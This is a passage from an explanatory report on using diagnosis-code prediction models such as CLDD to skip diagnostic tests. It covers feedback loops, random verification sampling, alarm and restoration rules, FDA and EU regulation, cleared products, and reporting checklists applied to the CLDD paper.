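Retraining a model on data collected after tests are dropped can perpetuate missed diagnoses. The 1,000 unflagged patients with the highest scores include 40 cases, a risk of 4%, and should be tested. If only a quarter of those cases are diagnosed, the risk in the new data would appear to be 1%, which is below the testing threshold. A retrained model could match the new data perfectly and still leave these patients untested.

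The distortion can also hide inequality between groups. Suppose people who receive little care have the higher true miss rate, but account for only two of the 20 cases that come to light. Their miss rate would then appear to be 0.11%, compared with 0.25% for everyone else.

If doctors accepted all 1,000 flags without testing, the records would contain 1,000 new codes, 880 of them false, and the model's positive predictive value, measured against those codes, would appear to be 100%. In a network model such as CLDD, each false code would also raise the disease's score for patients with similar records.

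Developers who judge models by later diagnoses can choose the wrong model even before a hospital adopts it. Of Jeong and colleagues' anaemia models, the one trained to predict diagnoses over the next five years predicted them best but was the worst at identifying people whose haemoglobin was already low.

### Predictions that make themselves true

Researchers call a prediction that changes what it predicts "performative". Fybish and Susnjak (2026) reviewed 84 works on the subject in *When Predictions Shape Reality*. In one of their examples, which closely resembles skipping tests, a bank that uses a model to approve loans later has repayment data only on the loans it approved.

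Most medical examples concern treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers an artificial lung only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get the treatment, and they die. When developers retrain the model on these deaths, it predicts 0%. Conversely, if a warning of septic shock leads doctors to treat a patient in time to prevent it, the warning looks like a false alarm.

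van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, proved that a model can harm patients while its AUC stays the same or rises. In their example, a clinic reserves radiotherapy for cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. Patients who would have benefited now die sooner, as the model predicted, and the gap between the two groups widens. The researchers also show that a model that is well calibrated both before and after its adoption is useless for decisions, because its use has changed nothing.

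These proofs don't carry over directly to testing. Withholding radiotherapy changes whether a patient survives, but withholding a blood test changes whether diabetes is recorded, not whether the patient has it today. That makes the loop easier to break, since a hospital can test some of the patients to find out whether they have the disease.

Missing results can also make a model look worse than it is, depending on how the hospital treats them. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated models that advise Stanford doctors against blood tests with predictable results. They left out patients with no result instead of counting them as healthy. This left only patients whose results were hard to predict, so the AUC appeared up to 20% lower than it was. A hospital might then abandon a model that works.

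### Testing a random sample of low scorers

A hospital can remedy both errors by giving the reference test to a random sample of the patients who would otherwise skip it. In Corbin and colleagues' simulation, software withheld its advice against testing from a random 5% of the patients who would have received it. The researchers then weighted these results as Begg and Greenes did. The corrected AUC matched the true one for all three blood tests, although the estimates became noisier as the random share shrank.

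The choice has to be random, because relying on the tests that doctors order against the model's advice would bring back verification bias.

In the worked example, testing 5% of the 9,000 unflagged patients would mean 450 tests a year, with about four cases expected among them. That is a rate of 0.89%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 2.3%, so one year's results can't establish whether the miss rate is above or below 1.31%. Five years would give 2,250 tests and about 20 cases, but the upper limit would still be above 1.31%, at just under 1.4%. Pooling over five years also assumes that the model, the coding and the patients stay the same. It would be quicker for nine similar hospitals to pool their results, giving about 4,050 tests in one year, roughly the number a hospital needs before adopting the model.

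Testing the sample reduces the number of tests avoided from 9,000 to 8,550. With the benefits and harms used to calculate the testing threshold, the harms of these 450 tests exceed their benefits by about 180 units, roughly the benefit of treating two cases. This net harm is small compared with the value of knowing how many cases the model misses.

A hospital can find more missed cases with the same number of tests by sampling high scorers more heavily. If it took 225 people from the 1,000 highest-scoring unflagged patients and 225 from the other 8,000, it would find about ten cases instead of four. After weighting for the unequal sampling, its estimate of the overall miss rate would be about as precise as before. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) proposes that insurers similarly choose claims to investigate at random, with a higher chance for more suspicious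 ones. Insurers usually investigate only suspicious claims, so they can learn the wrong signs of fraud.

Some fields can't use random checks. After a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support because they expect no recovery, and continuing it for a random 5% of these patients to check that prediction would be unethical. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) instead uses experts' judgments of what would have happened had life support continued. A hospital that has dropped a blood test can ethically test a random sample, because those patients get the test everyone used to get.

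Results from random testing could also help to retrain the model. Jeong and colleagues found that models trained on blood results from only 10% of their participants did as well as or better than models that used a statistical correction for missing diagnoses. But that 10% was more than 10,000 people, and four cases a year, though enough to monitor a model, are far too few to retrain it.

### Alarms and a rule for restoring the test

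Changes in the model's inputs show up much sooner than missed disease. *DEPLOYR* (2023) describes software at Stanford that tracks the averages of a model's inputs, predictions and outcomes, and can withhold predictions at random. In a silent run, all 12 models that predict blood results had a lower AUC on live patients than on old records. For abnormal sodium, the AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.71.

In the worked example, the hospital scores about 830 patients a month and flags about 83. If it flagged only 60 one month, chance would be unlikely to explain the drop, and someone should check whether codes are arriving late or a clinic's records have stopped coming through. Tracking the average number of codes per patient would also help. Staff should also run a check before a planned change takes effect, such as the American switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10 in 2015.

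Alarms on a model's inputs can't show whether it still finds disease. The Epic Sepsis Model was in use at hundreds of American hospitals before independent researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors hadn't noticed because they saw the alerts one patient at a time.

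Before a hospital drops the test, it therefore needs a written rule for when to bring it back. In the worked example, it might restore the test for everyone if the random sample finds eight or more cases in a year. If the miss rate stayed at 0.89%, this would happen by chance about one year in twenty. If the rate doubled, the hospital would reach that threshold in the first year only a little more than half the time. A second rule, to restore the test after 13 or more cases over two years, would detect a doubling about four times in five. Thousands of patients could skip a test they need before either threshold was reached, which is a good reason to keep testing for diseases where a year's delay is dangerous.

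A 5% sample is too small to protect minority groups. It would include only 95 of the 1,900 unflagged people who receive little care, and even if none of those 95 had the disease, the miss rate among the 1,900 could still be as high as 3%. The hospital could test a much larger share of this group, but it would be simpler to keep the routine test for anyone whose record is too short for the model to judge.

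Doctors should be able to order the test for any patient, whatever the model's score, and patients should be able to ask for it, because both notice things that the codes in the record leave out, such as weight loss or a parent's recent diagnosis. The hospital should keep the results of these tests apart from the random sample, since people tested for a reason are more likely to be ill and would inflate the estimated miss rate. For everyone else, the record should state "not tested" next to the score, so that the next doctor doesn't mistake a low score for a negative result.

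## Regulatory approval and reporting standards

Before adopting a model, a hospital needs to know whether the model is legally a medical device. If so, the company selling it usually needs authorisation, and a regulator will have looked at some evidence. Otherwise, the hospital may be the first to check the model.

### The American exemption for decision support

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that helps to diagnose disease. Congress exempted some software in December 2016. One exemption covers software for electronic patient records, but according to an FDA report on the law, it applies only if the software does not interpret or analyse the records. Models such as CLDD analyse records, so they would need the separate exemption for software that supports clinical decisions.

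The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the current guidance on that exemption, dated 29 January 2026. Software has to meet all four of these conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as an ECG trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
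4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Diagnosis codes easily meet the first condition. They mostly meet the second, although the FDA expects well-understood and accepted sources to support the information's relevance to the patient's care. A heart failure code in a model of heart disease should qualify, but an eye disease code that raises a patient's ZCoR-IPF score for lung scarring would be harder to justify.

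Under the third condition, software may offer a ranked list of possible diagnoses or tests, but not a specific diagnosis. The FDA relaxed this rule in January 2026. If only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, it is still a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements. For example, this applies to software that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The same software would stay under FDA oversight if it predicted a heart problem within the next 24 hours. A long-range dementia score such as ZeBRA might therefore avoid FDA oversight, while a sepsis alarm would not.

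Machine-learning models have most trouble with the fourth condition. The FDA recommends that developers describe the algorithm, its data and its validation in plain language, and that the software alert the doctor when an expected input is missing. The guidance gives the example of a program, trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The decision isn't urgent and the program only offers a list, but the FDA counts it as a device because doctors can't see which inputs it used, whether the validation data were independent, or what each recommendation was based on. CLDD would probably fail for similar reasons, since its developers concede that its predictions for individual patients are hard to interpret.

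The exemption covers only software for health professionals, so the browser version of Delphi-2M would be a medical device if a company offered it to patients as a guide to their own diagnosis.

### Advising a doctor and replacing a test

Suppose a diabetes model gives a patient a high score and lists the codes behind it. The doctor can read the reasons, disagree with them, or order a haemoglobin A1c test. If the model gives a low score and advises skipping the test, the doctor can see that the record contains little that suggests diabetes, but can't rule out undiagnosed diabetes without doing the test the model was supposed to replace.

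A model that replaces a test therefore fits the fourth condition for exemption badly, because the doctor has to rely primarily on the software. If the model cancelled the order itself, it would also fail the third condition, which excludes software meant to replace or direct a professional's judgment. The FDA's guidance has no example of software that advises against a first test. The closest example is an alert about redundant test orders, which can be exempt. UCLA's alert for haemoglobin A1c is of this type.

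The FDA also considers automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. One form is failing to act because the software gave no prompt. For example, a doctor might ignore a patient's tiredness and thirst because the model gave a low score.

No FDA document specifies the evidence needed to replace a test with a model based on diagnosis codes. Most devices reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A company claiming to replace a blood test with diagnosis codes would probably find no equivalent product. It would then need the De Novo route for new kinds of device, or full premarket approval if the risk were high. The FDA's 2007 statistical guidance on diagnostic tests recommends comparing a new test with a reference standard. When no accepted standard exists, it recommends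 reporting "agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity.

Developers also have less written advice than before. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports that the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January 2026.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can check. Its definition of a medical device includes products intended for the diagnosis, prediction or prognosis of disease. Under Rule 11, the class of software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment depends on the harm those decisions could cause.

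| Possible harm from the decision | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or irreversible deterioration in health | III |
| Serious deterioration in health, or a surgical operation | IIb |
| Anything less | IIa |

When a product could fall into several classes, the strictest one applies. A model for a slow, treatable disease might be in class IIa, but CLDD's 2,000 codes include heart attacks and cancers, so a product used to decide which to investigate could well be in class III.

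For all three classes, an independent organisation called a notified body assesses the product before sale. The manufacturer has to provide a clinical evaluation, which EU guidance from 2020 divides into three questions: whether the software's output is linked to the disease, whether the software processes its inputs correctly, and whether it works in the intended patients. The evaluation also has to weigh benefits and risks against existing alternatives, the obvious one being the test that the model is meant to replace.

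Because the software needs a notified body's review, it is also "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act. The manufacturer will have to manage risks throughout the product's life, keep technical records and logs, tell hospitals how to use the model and how accurate it is, and design it so that people can oversee it. The training data must be representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. That will be difficult for models trained on diagnosis codes, which are often missing. Hospitals will have duties too, including assigning trained staff to oversee the system and monitoring how it works.

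The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties for medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Software already on sale by then has to comply only if its design changes significantly, or by 2 August 2030 if its intended users are public authorities. The regulation also lets the European Commission limit AI Act requirements that duplicate equally protective product law, and the Commission must publish guidelines on the overlap by 1 August 2027. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a separate December 2025 proposal that would make the device rules the main framework for medical AI.

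Great Britain's device regulations date from 2002 and are based on older EU law. They put much diagnostic software in the lowest risk class, which manufacturers can certify themselves. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency has proposed moving such software into higher classes. Northern Ireland follows EU device rules.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the National Health Service, compares new diagnostic technologies with current practice, including the cost of the tests patients would otherwise have. This is the right comparison for a model that replaces a test, but manufacturers can sell a product that has not been compared in this way.

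### Products that read health records

Cleared products that work from diagnosis codes alone are hard to find, and none of the products described here is authorised to replace a test.

The US devices closest to diagnosing disease from health records without tests are those that look for signs of sepsis. The FDA (2026) cleared one of them, the Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device, on 30 April 2026 as a class II (moderate-risk) device. It runs on a hospital's record system but, epocrates reports, uses laboratory results as well as vital signs, drugs and clinicians' notes. According to Innolitics (2026), a consultancy that republishes FDA records, its stated use is "adjunctive", and it must not be the sole factor in judging whether a patient has sepsis.

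Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* (2026) reports that the study behind the clearance used existing records from 7,732 encounters at four hospitals. The study measured positive and negative agreement and positive predictive value.

epocrates also reports an 18% reduction in sepsis deaths at hospitals using the system. That figure resembles the result of a 2022 study in *Nature Medicine* of an earlier version, which compared patients whose alerts a clinician confirmed within three hours with patients whose alerts waited longer. The study was not randomised, and the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

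An older product, Sepsis ImmunoScore, combines health records with laboratory findings. Its De Novo authorisation came with specific requirements that apply after it goes on sale, according to Akin's *FDA Authorizes First AI-Enabled Test to Predict Sepsis*. Another cleared product, eCARTv5, scores a patient's risk of deteriorating in the next 24 hours. Innolitics describes how it shows doctors the odds of deterioration observed at each score, which is a good way to make a score usable.

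C the Signs comes closer to test-free detection because it estimates a patient's risk of cancer from medical records without further tests or imaging. More than 11,000 NHS professionals use it, according to Newsweek, and the company told the magazine that the FDA was reviewing it. AJMC's *Unlocking Early Colorectal Cancer Detection With Artificial Intelligence* describes a retrospective study that used 20 years of Mayo records. Dadhania, who declares employment with the company, evaluated the software's lung cancer predictions on the same data platform in *Leveraging electronic medical records for early lung cancer diagnosis*. The software's purpose is to send patients at risk for a test or to a specialist.

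Cleared programs that read ECGs have the same purpose. Debbarma (2026) describes one from Anumana that helps doctors decide when to investigate possible pulmonary hypertension, for instance with ultrasound. Another, EchoNext, looks for structural heart disease. NewYork-Presbyterian reports that researchers ran it on nearly 85,000 patients who had never had a heart ultrasound and flagged about 9%. Roughly half of the flagged patients then had a scan, and nearly three-quarters of those scanned had the disease. That amounts to well over 2,000 diagnoses, but these figures don't show how many of the 77,000 or so unflagged patients also had the disease.

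Readers can look up a product in the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, a public list of authorised devices. A product that isn't listed may still be legal to sell, since exempt software needs no authorisation.

### Too strict or too lax

Some critics think American regulation has held back useful software. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) recounts complaints that the FDA's 2022 guidance added conditions with no basis in the law and discouraged innovation. A petition that the FDA (2025) published for comment would exempt several kinds of radiology software from premarket notification.

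In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for views on how to evaluate and monitor devices that use generative AI, which could include language-model systems like MAI-DxO. Patients, health providers and companies sent in hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that a badly designed framework could delay patients' access to useful tools. It supports judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do.

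Delaying authorisation harms people who would otherwise get no test. If the hospital in the worked example tests nobody, each year's delay would leave 120 people undiagnosed whose disease the model could have helped to find. But if the hospital already tests everyone, a year's delay would protect the 80 people whose disease the model would miss.

Others worry that software reaches patients with too little scrutiny. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the FDA issued its January changes without seeking public comment, which is unusual for revisions of that size. Exempt software can be sold without a clinical study, and its makers don't have to report malfunctions to the FDA as device makers do. Hundreds of hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, for example, even though it had no FDA clearance.

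Clearance doesn't guarantee strong evidence. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a vendor's guide, cites a review of 691 cleared AI devices, of which only 1.6% had data from a randomised trial and fewer than 1% had reported data on patients' health outcomes.

Models that hospitals build themselves are also difficult to regulate. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* summarises a proposal by Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, for Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He thinks these models should be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated.

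Each side has a point about a different use of the software. Light rules make sense for a model that suggests tests for people who now get none, provided that someone counts the false alarms. A model that replaces a test needs a prospective study of the patients who would go untested. The American exemption depends instead on the software's inputs, its users and whether they can review its reasoning. A slow, well-explained model that advises against tests could therefore face less scrutiny than an alarm that prompts doctors to order more tests.

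### Five checklists for reading a study

If regulators have not examined a model, or have published only a short summary, a hospital has to judge the studies itself. Researchers have agreed on several checklists that can help.

| Checklist | What it covers | What to look for if patients will skip a test |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024), 27 items | Reports on developing or evaluating a prediction model | The intended use, how researchers defined the disease, missing data, calibration, results by patient group |
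| PROBAST+AI (2025), 34 questions | Judging the quality and risk of bias of such studies | Whether the patients match the intended ones, and whether every input was available when the model made its prediction |
| STARD-AI (2025), 40 items | Reports comparing a diagnostic AI with a reference test | Who had the reference test, how soon, and a table of results for people with and without the disease |
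| DECIDE-AI (2022), 17 AI-specific items and 10 general ones | Reports on a system's first small-scale use in a clinic | How often doctors followed or overrode the model, and any errors or harm |
| CONSORT-AI (2020), 14 items added to the standard list | Reports on randomised trials | The version tested, how it handled missing inputs, and an analysis of its mistakes |

PROBAST+AI is for judging how well researchers did a study, and the other four are for judging how completely they reported it. Researchers can satisfy a reporting item by admitting a weakness. If they report that nobody checked calibration, for example, the model may still be badly calibrated.

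STARD-AI is the most useful of the five checklists for judging a claim that a model can replace a test. None of the five has a specific item for the miss rate, but readers can calculate it from the table that STARD-AI requires. Its flow diagram shows how many patients reached each stage of the study, which reveals selective testing. For Lu and colleagues' heart failure model, the diagram would show that cardiologists reviewed only flagged patients.

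DECIDE-AI suits a study like the porphyria project, and CONSORT-AI suits the dementia trial in Indianapolis. For a trial in which patients skip a test, readers also need the CONSORT extension for non-inferiority trials, because it covers the choice of margin and CONSORT-AI does not.

### The checklist applied to CLDD

Zhao and colleagues' early methods paper compares algorithms on existing data, and TRIPOD+AI covers such work. STARD-AI, DECIDE-AI and CONSORT-AI are for studies that nobody has yet done with CLDD, so it would be unfair to criticize the paper for not meeting them.

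| TRIPOD+AI topic | Reported | Missing from the main article |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Confirmatory tests for each patient's top few predictions | Which patients, which diseases, and which current tests doctors would stop ordering |
| Patients | Database and version, selection rules, number of patients | How patients left out by the selection rules differ from those included |
| Disease status | Later diagnosis codes | Any reference test |
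| Inputs | Diagnosis codes, age, sex and race | A consistent account of whether the model uses prescriptions and procedures |
| Missing data | The assumption that most blanks mean no disease | A check of how the results change if the assumption is wrong |
| Performance | Five ranking measures, averaged over ten runs | Confidence intervals, calibration, results for each disease |
| Fairness | How the model encodes age, sex and race | Results for each group |
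| Openness | Code on GitHub, data available to approved researchers, a statement of no competing interests | A study protocol |

In their discussion, Zhao and colleagues list prescriptions and procedures among CLDD's inputs, but the equations in their Methods section use only diagnoses and demographic details. A hospital would need to know which description is right before connecting the model to its records.

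The missing confidence intervals make it harder to assess the paper's main claim, that CLDD outperforms competing models. CLDD's recall was only 0.0047 higher than that of the best competing model. Zhao and colleagues trained CLDD ten times and report the average, but they don't report how much the ten results varied or how many times they trained each competing model. If results vary by 0.005 from one run to the next, the difference could be partly due to chance.

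A reviewer using PROBAST+AI would probably rate the study at high risk of bias if its results were used as evidence about detecting disease, because of how it split the codes, chose its settings and decided who had a disease. These weaknesses matter less for comparing how well the six algorithms complete a list of codes, since all six were given the same task.

Zhao and colleagues plot diseases and patients as points on charts, and related diseases, such as high blood pressure and coronary artery disease, appear close together. They write that the charts "help validate" that CLDD can reduce reliance on costly tests. The charts are reasonable evidence that the model has learned which diseases occur together, but they don't show what happens to a patient who goes without a test.

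Because the code and data are available, another team could fill some of the gaps without recruiting patients, by publishing the spread of results across runs, the accuracy for each disease and the results for each age group. Finding out which patients actually had the diseases would require new tests.
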